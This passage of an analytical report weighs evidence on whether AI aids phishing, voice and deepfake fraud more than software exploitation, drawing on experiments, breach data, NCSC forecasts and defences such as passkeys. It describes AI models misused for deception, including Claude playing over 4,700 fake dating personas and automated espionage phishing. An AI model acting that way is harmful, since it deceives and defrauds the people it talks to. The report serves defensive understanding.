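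One test of deception had a similar result. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports on a study of romance scams, in which the scammer builds a personal relationship before asking for something. Bots persuaded 46% of people to install a suspicious app, compared with 18% for human scammers. Installing an app is closer than making a donation to what an attacker wants from an employee, but few workplace attacks begin with a romantic relationship.

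The AI's advantage is less certain over the phone. Nobody can take in 300 words in a second, so a spoken conversation imposes much the same limits that removed the AI's lead over the debaters. Automated calls would still cost less, since an attacker can ring many people at once without paying anyone to talk to them. In controlled tests, AI callers have persuaded volunteers, including some who had been warned about voice phishing, to reveal sensitive information.

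*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 4,100 people and 12 interviews. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines whether listeners can distinguish synthetic voices from human ones in voice-phishing scenarios. An employee may still comply with a caller who sounds artificial if the story is believable, or refuse one who sounds human. A trial comparable to the university email test would have AI and human callers ring a company's help desk without notice and ask for the same password reset.

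### From a click to a breach

In both email experiments, the link led to a harmless page, so neither shows how many people would then have typed in a password, approved a sign-in or run a file, or whether the employer's systems would have stopped the attack. The cost of a harmful click is c / (p × q), where q is now the chance that a click leads to real harm. If hardening reduces q to one in 100, the automated cost rises from 29 cents to $29, and the hand-written cost from about $14 to about $1,450. Even $29 is trivial compared with a $40,000 invoice, so hardening can't rely on making attacks too expensive to try and has to protect a company by making them fail.

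The calculation also leaves out the attacker's work after the click. A person or program has to use each stolen password before the victim changes it, then find something of value in the account. Nineteen clicks from Aldery would be of little use to an attacker who had time to follow up only two.

Click rates also miss some attacks. Joan, for example, redirected the Norrby payment without clicking on anything. Click rates also don't show whether anyone reported the attack. Two companies with the same click rate face different risks if employees report the email within minutes at one and nobody mentions it at the other. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting leaked passwords and reports as well as clicks.

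TU Braunschweig exempted the test emails from its spam filter, so the click rates apply only to messages that reach the inbox. The exemption may have made little difference, because the university's commercial filter and security system flagged only one of the 3,949 test emails the researchers ran through it. However, the researchers note that a filter could have blocked the campaign once someone had spotted its reused sender names.

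Language models may make better filters. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It identified about 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms, at less than a cent per email. With only 18 legitimate emails, however, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in a busy office. Claude also detected all the AI-written emails that the volunteers had received, while GPT-4o detected only 15% of them.

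All the models in the email experiments are now old. Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024, Francia and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025, and the largest models in the university test were a small fraction of the size of leading commercial ones. There is no strong reason to treat the 24.2% for hand-written emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. Their specialist had only seven minutes per person, and a model can read far more in that time. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, newer models outperformed experts who had prepared for hours. Current models would probably get more than 10% of the same university staff to click, but these experiments can't show how many more.

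## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

The click experiments measured what models can do when researchers run them. Attackers' use of the same models is harder to observe. AI companies see how their own customers use their products, email-security firms see the messages they intercept, and victims often never learn whether a person or a program deceived them. These observers disagree about how much of attackers' AI use goes into deception, largely because they see different parts of it.

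### Accounts banned by Anthropic

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, most of which involved building and hiding malicious software.

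| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer already broken into | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of phishing fell by 8.6% and observations of attackers developing their own tools fell by 12%. Observations of attackers listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a slight shift from preparing attacks to working inside networks. The changes are small and could also reflect which accounts Anthropic happened to catch in each half.

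The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Spear phishing was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, probably because attackers of every kind use it. A request for help with it therefore doesn't identify the most dangerous users. This finding doesn't measure how much AI improves the emails. The few users who used Claude to move through a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives such techniques more weight.

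These figures can't show whether attackers use AI more for software or for deception, because of how the accounts were selected. The sample covers only users of Anthropic's models whom the company detected and banned under the cyber-related parts of its rules, so people banned for fraud may not appear. The researchers also kept only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

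Differences in detection alone could produce a large imbalance among banned accounts. Malicious code often looks malicious, but an email asking Joan Petrie to update a supplier's bank details looks like office work. Suppose that equal numbers of criminals used a model to write malware and to write fraudulent emails, and that the company caught 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. Ten of every eleven banned accounts would then belong to malware writers.

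### A Russian group that automated its phishing

The most detailed case study of AI-enabled deception in Anthropic's September 2026 report is about a Russian espionage group that used hotel guest records to choose targets. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

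The group used AI throughout its phishing operation, starting with gathering information from public sources and building lists of people to target. Automated workflows then set up the websites and servers for each campaign, sent the emails, and monitored who fell for them. The operators chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' instructions. AI also helped extract and organise the hundreds of gigabytes of data the group stole.

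Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or planned to target, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. In a campaign against diplomatic and government staff, the group abused a cloud email provider's genuine sign-in process and obtained mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

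Anthropic could see the group's requests, so the group's use of AI is well established. How much AI helped is less certain, because Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments long before language models could write a convincing email, and Anthropic gives no success rate for the group's phishing with or without AI. The clearest gain is in labour, since a few people could do work that would otherwise need a larger team. That could matter more to criminals than to a state, which can afford staff. Anthropic found similar automation among financially motivated groups and individuals.

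### Automated conversation in consumer fraud

The only case in the report's section on scams and fraud involves consumers. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. At one minute per message, the studio would have needed about 490 full-time employees to write them.

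This case is good evidence that criminals can already automate long deceptive conversations, which Schneier and Raghavan considered the real limit on scams. However, users came to the apps for conversation, and the studio earned money by charging them small amounts for more messages. An employee who receives an unexpected request to change a supplier's bank details has less reason to keep talking. The studio also still needed paid workers, who were behind about one profile in four and made the live video calls and social media contacts that persuaded users the app was genuine.

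### What criminals discuss among themselves

Hughes, Collier and Thomas distrust this kind of case study. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), they argue that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and point out that AI companies rarely publish the data behind their reports. They instead studied what criminals tell each other, using a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels.

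The researchers' main sample contained 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and selected 3,203 for close reading. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Hughes and colleagues found that criminals were very interested in AI, but that it had caused little disruption. Novices mostly failed to write attack software with a chatbot and did better with ready-made scripts. Skilled programmers saved some time on ordinary coding. The criminals who changed their methods most were those running bot accounts, writing the first message to a potential victim, or carrying out frauds that depend on deceiving people.

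This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the banned accounts, where malware dominated. Both can be true, because Anthropic's sample favours people who used a programming tool for something visibly malicious, while forum members mostly discuss ways to make money. An AI company may never notice a criminal who uses a chatbot to polish an email. The forum study is also incomplete, because it did not cover state groups or organised crime, and people with a profitable method have a reason not to share it.

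Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found very little talk of AI on Dread, a large dark-web forum. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine of its communities, covering February 2018 to January 2026, and searched them for AI terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". The search matched 1,102 items (0.30%), 62% of them in the hacking community. A community about defrauding banks had three matches, and one about laundering the proceeds had five.

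Word-search matches for AI on the forum rose from 1.4 a month to 29.1 after the release of ChatGPT. But the search counts mentions of AI rather than its use, and someone who has a chatbot correct a scam email has little reason to mention it. The near-absence of AI from the laundering section is more informative, because posts there drew more replies than posts in any other part of the forum. Members evidently had problems to discuss, but they rarely suggested AI as a solution. That fits Herley's argument that turning access into cash is a separate bottleneck, which better writing does not remove.

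### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers can examine the emails themselves instead of relying on what criminals disclose, but nobody knows for certain who or what wrote a given message. Asaf Cidon of Columbia University told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that almost all earlier research on the question had been "extremely anecdotal and speculative".

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. To check their measurements, they assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those that a detector labelled as AI-written were false alarms (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025).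 They also tested their three detectors on emails they had generated with language models.

With both error rates, it is possible to correct the raw count. Let F be the share of current emails that a detector flags, f the share it flags among the older emails, and s the share of AI-written emails it catches. The true share of AI-written emails is then

(F − f) / (s − f)

For example, suppose a detector flags 16% of current emails and 2% of older ones. The true share of AI-written emails is about 14% if the detector catches all of them, and about 21% if it catches only 70%. The correction assumes that false alarms are as common now as they were in 2022, which might not hold if the subjects of scam emails have changed.

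All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages. Security companies have published much higher figures for targeted fraud.

| Who produced or cited the figure | Type of email | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam | At least 51% |
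| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise | At least 14% |
| VIPRE, a security company | Business email compromise | 40% |
| Kaseya, a software company, citing industry research | Business email compromise | 40% |
| Kaseya, citing industry research | Phishing | 83% |

The VIPRE figure comes from BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated*, and the Kaseya figures from IT Pro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). The two 40% figures may not be independent, since Kaseya was repeating other companies' research. The numbers also measure different things, as Kaseya's 83% covers any use of AI in an email, which could include correcting a few words. Without knowing a vendor's false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how many human-written emails it counted as AI-generated.

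The academic estimate is better founded but also has limits. It comes from one company's customers, and CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) notes that the emails came from English-speaking countries. In other countries, attackers who don't speak the local language may use AI more. The sample also excludes any email that Barracuda failed to detect, and it is now 20 months old, so the current shares are probably higher.

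AI writes a larger share of spam than of targeted fraud, although good writing ought to matter more in targeted fraud. One reason may be that a business email compromise message is often only a line or two long, such as a note from somebody posing as the boss and asking for a quick reply. A person can write that in seconds. Spammers need large numbers of slightly different messages, and Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers used models to produce them.

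The share of emails that AI writes does not measure uplift either. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typing and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. A spammer who starts using AI for this adds to the 51% even if no more recipients fall for the message.

The tailoring that worked in experiments was still uncommon in an analysis of real phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* examined 6,000 emails drawn at random from a collection run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body to which people report phishing. Three language models classified 3,937 as spear phishing. Only 8.6% of these counted as personalised, compared with at least three-quarters of the spear phishing emails the researchers generated with AI.

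The models apparently applied the label "spear phishing" loosely, since so few of these emails were tailored to anyone. Reported emails are also an unrepresentative sample. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants were less likely to report more detailed messages, so the best-tailored attacks are probably missing from a collection of reported emails. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most attackers were not yet doing what the experiments showed was possible for a few cents.

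### Impersonation inside companies

The best-known case of AI deception against a company happened in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million). Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was fake, and Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

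The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is therefore as strong as outsiders can expect. AI probably made a difference, because the email alone had not worked. The case also shows how a company can mistake a second message for an independent check. The video call seemed to confirm the email, but the fraudsters had arranged the call. An out-of-band check would have meant calling the finance chief on a number Arup already had.

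The attacks on British retailers in spring 2025 did far more damage, without any confirmed use of AI. Marks & Spencer's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone with that person's details, and that a third party was involved. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million. At the Co-op, intruders got an employee's password reset. Commentators have linked both attacks to Scattered Spider. Its members were persuading help desks to reset passwords before voice cloning became cheap, since a fluent caller with the right personal details did not need a synthetic voice.

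Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters used AI extensively in 2026 to break into systems and steal data, but the reported cases do not establish that they used it to deceive employees. Anthropic reports that they phoned employees, sent phishing messages and imitated companies' web addresses to get access, but it does not attribute the phone calls to AI. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials, many of which they had collected by scanning published apps and code. Their victims included an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records. In one theft, they took sign-in data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

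A few well-documented cases can't show how common such attacks are. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 297 senior security leaders that the consultancy Gartner ran between March and May 2026. In the previous 12 months, 41% had recorded at least one social engineering incident with a deepfake (synthetic audio or video of a person) in an audio call to an employee, and 36% had recorded one in a video call. Ordinary methods were more widespread, with some form of email phishing affecting 79% of the organisations and phishing by voice or text message affecting 58%.

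Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives figures from the previous year's survey of 302 leaders, of whom 43% reported an audio deepfake incident and 37% a video one. With about 300 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of five to six points even if the sample is random, so the two years' results are indistinguishable and show no rise, despite the article's title. A higher figure of 62% from the 2025 survey includes attempts to fool automated face and voice checks, in which the attacker doesn't deceive an employee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*.

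The survey counts organisations with at least one incident, so a bank that received 500 fake calls would add no more to the total than a manufacturer that received one. Unsuccessful incidents also count, and Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, describes the audio incidents as "attempts".

Respondents also had to know that a voice was synthetic. A security chief usually hears about a suspicious call from the employee who took it, and seldom has a recording to analyse. Employees may mistake a skilled human impersonator or a poor connection for a deepfake, and the organisation may never discover the most convincing fakes. If respondents counted deepfake calls as voice phishing, about seven in ten of the organisations with any voice or text phishing had received at least one deepfake call. That share seems high for attacks that rarely appear in detailed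 public accounts, so some respondents may have been guessing.

Figures for financial losses have the same weakness. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI data for 2025 showing more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud and losses above $893 million. That is about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites reported losses of $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. The $893 million figure covers many kinds of fraud, including fraud against individuals, so it is a poor guide to what companies lose.

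Both totals depend on victims recognising AI, so they could be far too low or include cases that had nothing to do with AI. Victims can easily recognise a cloned voice after learning that the real person never called. Text gives them much less evidence. Joan Petrie could tell the police exactly how much Aldery had paid into the false Norrby account, but not whether a person or a model had written the email.

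## Whether attacks on people gain more than attacks on software

Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so counts of AI-enabled crime can't show whether AI has helped attacks on people more than attacks on software. Better evidence comes from the NCSC's detailed forecast of January 2024, which readers can check against later events, and from Verizon's records of how intruders get into organisations.

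### Scoring the 2024 forecast

The NCSC graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the following two years. Its four grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Task | Novice criminals, less skilled hackers for hire, hacktivists | Organised criminals, firms that sell to states, other capable states | Most capable states |
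|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering and obtaining passwords | Significant uplift, from a low base | Uplift | Uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Moderate uplift, from a low base | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

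A "realistic possibility" is slightly less than an even chance on the probability scale that British intelligence assessors use. Deception therefore outranks malware and exploits for every class of attacker. The NCSC did not define the grades in hours, money or successful attacks, so readers can check the order of the rows but not how far apart they are.

The forecast for social engineering has held up well. CPO Magazine reports that by its 2025 annual review, the NCSC had seen all the major state-backed groups use AI, including for fully automated spear phishing. The university experiment by Czybik and colleagues also implies that automation cuts the cost per click to about a fiftieth. The forecast's top grade, which it gave to novices, is harder to check because neither of the two email trials compared novices with and without AI. The best support is the forum study by Hughes and colleagues,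 which found that people running bot accounts and scams changed their methods more than would-be hackers did.

The grade for reconnaissance was probably too low for skilled attackers. The best profiling system that Chen and colleagues tested found about six times as many facts as human experts in a similar time. However, reconnaissance also includes looking for computers with known flaws, and the NCSC expected AI to make that search quicker and more precise. Better reconnaissance therefore helps attacks on software as well as people.

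The hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues is a rare direct check on the NCSC's forecast for malware and exploits, because it ran during the last five months of the forecast period. AI appeared to help novices more than technically trained participants, as the NCSC predicted, but most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had used AI for 15 documented techniques, and some had used it for 40 or 50. Most were well known, which fits the NCSC's expectation that AI would mainly make existing methods more efficient.

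The forecast was least accurate about the stages of an attack that follow a break-in. The NCSC's 2025 review already mentioned state groups automating those stages, and Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who used AI to take over a company's cloud systems within hours. The error is clearer in the case of criminals, because a state with plenty of skilled staff may gain little from such automation.

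The NCSC's ranking depended on its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". Its glossary gives the example of artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. That assumption was too narrow, because by autumn 2026 ordinary improvement from one model to the next had enabled OpenAI's models to break into AISI's simulated company network without help.

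The NCSC also said it would recognise attackers' effective use of AI by a rise in the number, complexity and impact of attacks. According to Constantin, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026. It supported the victims in 337 of these cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. These totals don't distinguish attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't, so even a large change from the year before would be weak evidence about AI.

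### What the NCSC changed

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, which put AI-assisted attacks on software flaws first, has no uplift table. It also dropped the assumption that there would be no breakthrough and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

Its view of who would benefit changed much less. It still expected only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced attacks in the near term, and it expected novices to gain mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption, again from a low base. The revision therefore gave more weight to software flaws without predicting that every criminal would soon be able to find them.

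In late 2026 the NCSC published a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter of its annual review, the agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

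Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributed most of the danger to old software flaws. In a speech that Martin previewed, he expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a new scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". A month later, the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* extended the warning to all organisations.

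Other official and legal commentary has a similar emphasis. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned in June 2026 that AI would transform attack and defence within months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects AI to make phishing and impersonation more convincing, but considers faster exploitation of known flaws the immediate concern.

None of this means deception gained less than the NCSC predicted in 2024. The agency may have changed its emphasis because deception had already become easy, while attacks on software were changing quickly. Its warning is about what will change next and doesn't measure how much each kind of attack has gained so far.

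### How intruders got in

Verizon's breach data are the largest source of evidence on how attacks start. The figures for entry routes come from the 19,905 breaches left after Verizon excluded those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. The table includes manufacturers and smaller businesses because Aldery Pumps is both.

| | All organisations | Manufacturers | Small and medium-sized businesses |
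|---|---|---|---|
| Started with an exploited software flaw | 31% | 38% | 26% |
| Started with phishing | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Started with stolen credentials | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Started with pretexting | 6% | Not given | Not given |
| Involved a human element at any stage | 62% | 56% | 45% |

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the top entry point for breaches for the first time in the report's 19 years. Phishing's share did not change from the previous year, while pretexting (Verizon's term for building trust through an invented scenario, often over the phone) became a more common way to start ransomware and extortion attacks.

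The first row supports the view that attacks on software gain more from AI, and the last supports the view that people are the more exposed side, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. The 62% covers far more than deception, including ordinary mistakes, and only 16% of all breaches fall into the category that Verizon calls "Social Engineering".

The ranking of entry routes also depends on how stolen credentials are classified. Phishing and pretexting together account for 22% of breaches, less than the 31% for software flaws. If deception was also behind every stolen credential, the total would rise to 35% and deception would rank first. The true figure is in between, because some passwords come from fake sign-in pages and others from infostealers or old leaks. The NCSC's figures have the same problem. Four routes were behind 88% of incidents at large organisations: exploiting public-facing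 applications, exploiting remote services, phishing and misusing valid accounts. The last category doesn't show how the intruder obtained the account.

Many breaches also combine the two kinds of attack. In one region, where outsiders were behind 99% of breaches, 42% started with an exploited flaw and 71% had a human element. Those figures add to 113%, so at least one breach in ten involved both.

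Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person, so its breach figures understate deception aimed directly at payments. Joan Petrie's payment to the false Norrby account would not qualify, because Aldery lost money but disclosed no data.

Reports from victims can produce a different ranking. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* lists phishing and credential harvesting as the most common type among the 1,164 incidents reported to New Zealand's NCSC in early 2026. But individuals suffered NZ$5.2 million of the NZ$5.6 million in direct losses, so the figures describe the public at least as much as companies.

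### Why shares don't measure uplift

Suppose a group of companies has 100 breaches one year, 16 of which start with phishing, and 200 the next year, 32 of which start with phishing. Phishing's share is still 16%, but the number of phishing breaches has doubled. To detect such a rise, researchers would need the number of breaches per company, and preferably the number of attempts as well. Verizon's count of more than 22,000 breaches is its largest ever, but it can't be used as a rate because it depends partly on who contributes data.

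Attackers also choose between methods, so each method's share of attacks can change much more than its uplift from AI. If a breach costs $100 through deception and $110 through a software flaw, an attacker who cares only about cost will choose deception. If AI then halves the cost of deception to $50 and cuts the cost of exploiting the flaw by 60%, to $44, that attacker will switch to software. Deception's share of attacks falls even though AI has halved its cost.

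Better blocking of phishing emails could have the same effect, because attackers would then rely more on software flaws even without AI. One sign of such an improvement is that attackers increasingly phone and text employees. In phishing simulations, the median click rate for these methods was 40% higher than for email, although the estimate comes from only 35 campaigns. The at-a-glance summary in Verizon's press release describes this as a 40% rise in success, but the comparison is with email, not with the year before.

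The data end in November 2025, so the latest models could not have caused the rise of software flaws to first place. The 31% is therefore poor evidence of what current AI can do, but it also means attackers were already finding plenty of unpatched systems.

### More flaws and slow repairs

Organisations were already falling behind on fixing software flaws. In Verizon's data, the share of critical flaws that they fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, but the median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

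If an organisation had 100 critical flaws in the first year and fixed 38, then had 150 in the second year and fixed 26%, or 39, it would have done about the same amount of repair work each year. But the number of flaws left open would have risen from 62 to 111. This calculation is approximate because it combines an overall share with a median. It suggests that organisations had no spare capacity when the work increased, not that they became careless.

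The work of fixing software flaws has since increased much faster. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed over 1,000 in a month.

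VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That is 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 if the share was the same, so attackers are using about twice as many. Martin reported in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of discoveries. Both can be true if attackers are spreading a similar number of break-ins over more flaws, or if the counts lag behind events. In either case, an organisation has to patch twice as many dangerous flaws.

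The total also exaggerates how much more vulnerable software has become. When AI finds an old flaw, the discovery adds a new record for a weakness that may have existed for years. Once somebody knows about the flaw, the danger depends on whether an attacker or the software's maintainer acts first.

### Repairing software and repairing people

In the long run, software is easier to defend than staff. One patch protects every organisation that installs it. A program also contains a limited number of flaws at any time, so attackers have fewer to use if developers remove flaws faster than they add them. Warning an employee about changed bank details protects only her, and only against that story, and her employer loses the benefit if she changes jobs. There is also no way to find and remove every false story an employee would believe.

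AI strengthens this advantage because developers can use it to look for flaws before attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were at first unavailable to the public while vendors used them to fix their products. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, quotes an NCSC official on flaws that once took the British government "weeks or months" to find. One government project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential problems in live systems. Horne therefore thinks the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use these tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

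In the short run, software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Many of the reports may be recent, so the rate could improve, but a maintainer still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* describes the resulting work as costly and slow for every organisation.

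The time available to fix software flaws is shrinking too. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* warns that the leading models can reportedly find a flaw and build an exploit in hours instead of months. The agency had no sign that attackers were misusing this ability when it wrote the advisory.

The damage from faster exploits depends on how quickly an organisation patches. Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw five days after its disclosure, and a company patches it after 43 days, the median repair time in Verizon's data. The company is exposed for 38 days. If AI lets attackers start after one day, it is exposed for 42 days, only 11% more. For a company that patches after seven days, exposure rises from two days to six. Faster exploits therefore remove much of the advantage that companies gain by patching quickly. Companies that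 patch slowly suffer more from the growing number of flaws than from faster exploits.

Some repairs are also outside a company's control. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and Aldery can't install updates on a supplier's servers. Weaknesses in accounts also aren't always quicker to fix than flaws in programs. Verizon found that resolving half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on third parties' cloud accounts took almost eight months.

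A company can change a rule for all its staff at once, for example by refusing to accept new bank details by email, so the contrast between one patch and one employee is too simple on the human side as well. Such a rule works more like a patch than a warning does, because it doesn't require employees to recognise the deception. Each company still has to adopt the rule separately, whereas Microsoft can send the same update to all its customers.

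### What a fair comparison would measure

Even with perfect data, the answer could depend on whether "gains more" means a larger relative increase or a larger absolute one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attempts, AI raises the number of successful deceptions from 50 to 100 and the number of successful attacks on software from 1 to 20. Software attacks gain more in relative terms, because their successes increase 20-fold while successful deceptions only double. Deceptions gain more in absolute terms, with 50 additional successes compared with 19 for software attacks. A company deciding where to spend money should care most about the added losses, while a forecaster looking for rapid change may learn more from the ratio.

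A trial could measure how much AI helps each kind of attack by randomly assigning attackers of similar skill to four groups. Two groups would try to get in by deception, one with AI and one without, and the other two would try to get in through software, again one with AI and one without. All four would need the same goal, such as reading the finance office's email, because a click on a link can't be compared with a complete break-in. The targets would be consenting organisations with real staff and working security teams.

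The existing experiments fall short of this. The email trials used much weaker models than AISI did and measured nothing after the click, while AISI measured a complete intrusion into a network without defenders. Comparing their results therefore mixes the difference between deceiving people and attacking software with the effect of two years of progress in AI.

Researchers comparing the two kinds of attack would have to count the full cost of each, from choosing a target to using the access, including human labour and failed attempts as well as model fees. They would also need to record how many other organisations a successful method would work on. They would have to let the defenders use AI too, since a gain is of little use to an attacker if it disappears when the target runs a better filter or scans its own software.

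Such a trial would be large. If AI doubled the success rate of one kind of attack from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. To distinguish a rise from 5% to 10% for deception from a rise from 5% to 15% for software attacks, they would need about 980 attempts in each of four groups, or nearly 4,000 in total, whereas Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants.

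The evidence so far supports different answers for different periods. Deception probably gained more from AI up to the end of 2025, as the NCSC predicted, because models could already write good emails but were still of limited help with difficult break-ins. Since then, the largest measured improvement has been in attacks on software, in AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. No one has published an equally demanding test of the same models against employees, so it is unclear whether deception has improved as much.

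The trial would also need a fifth group that could use AI and choose its own mix of methods, because real intruders can phone the help desk for a password and then use a model to search the network for a flaw. If that group did much better than the others, the gain would come from the combination, and an organisation that protected only its staff or only its software would still be exposed.

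## Technical defences that hold when someone is deceived

Phishing-resistant sign-in requires something an employee can't read out over the phone or type into a web page, so an attacker who tricks them into revealing a password can do very little with the password alone. No other defence for when staff are deceived has a better record in real attacks. But attackers can also get access without a false sign-in page, and each of those methods needs its own control.

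### How phishing-resistant sign-in works

Suppose Joan Petrie starts signing in to Aldery's email service with a security key, a small device that plugs into her computer. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or laptop.

1. At registration, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and the email service stores the other, the public key, with Joan's account. The pair works only for the web address where she registered it.
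2. When Joan signs in, the service sends her browser a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the device looks for a private key that belongs to that address.
4. Joan touches the device, which signs the challenge and the address.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

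In symbols, the device returns

signature = Sign(private key, A + H(C))

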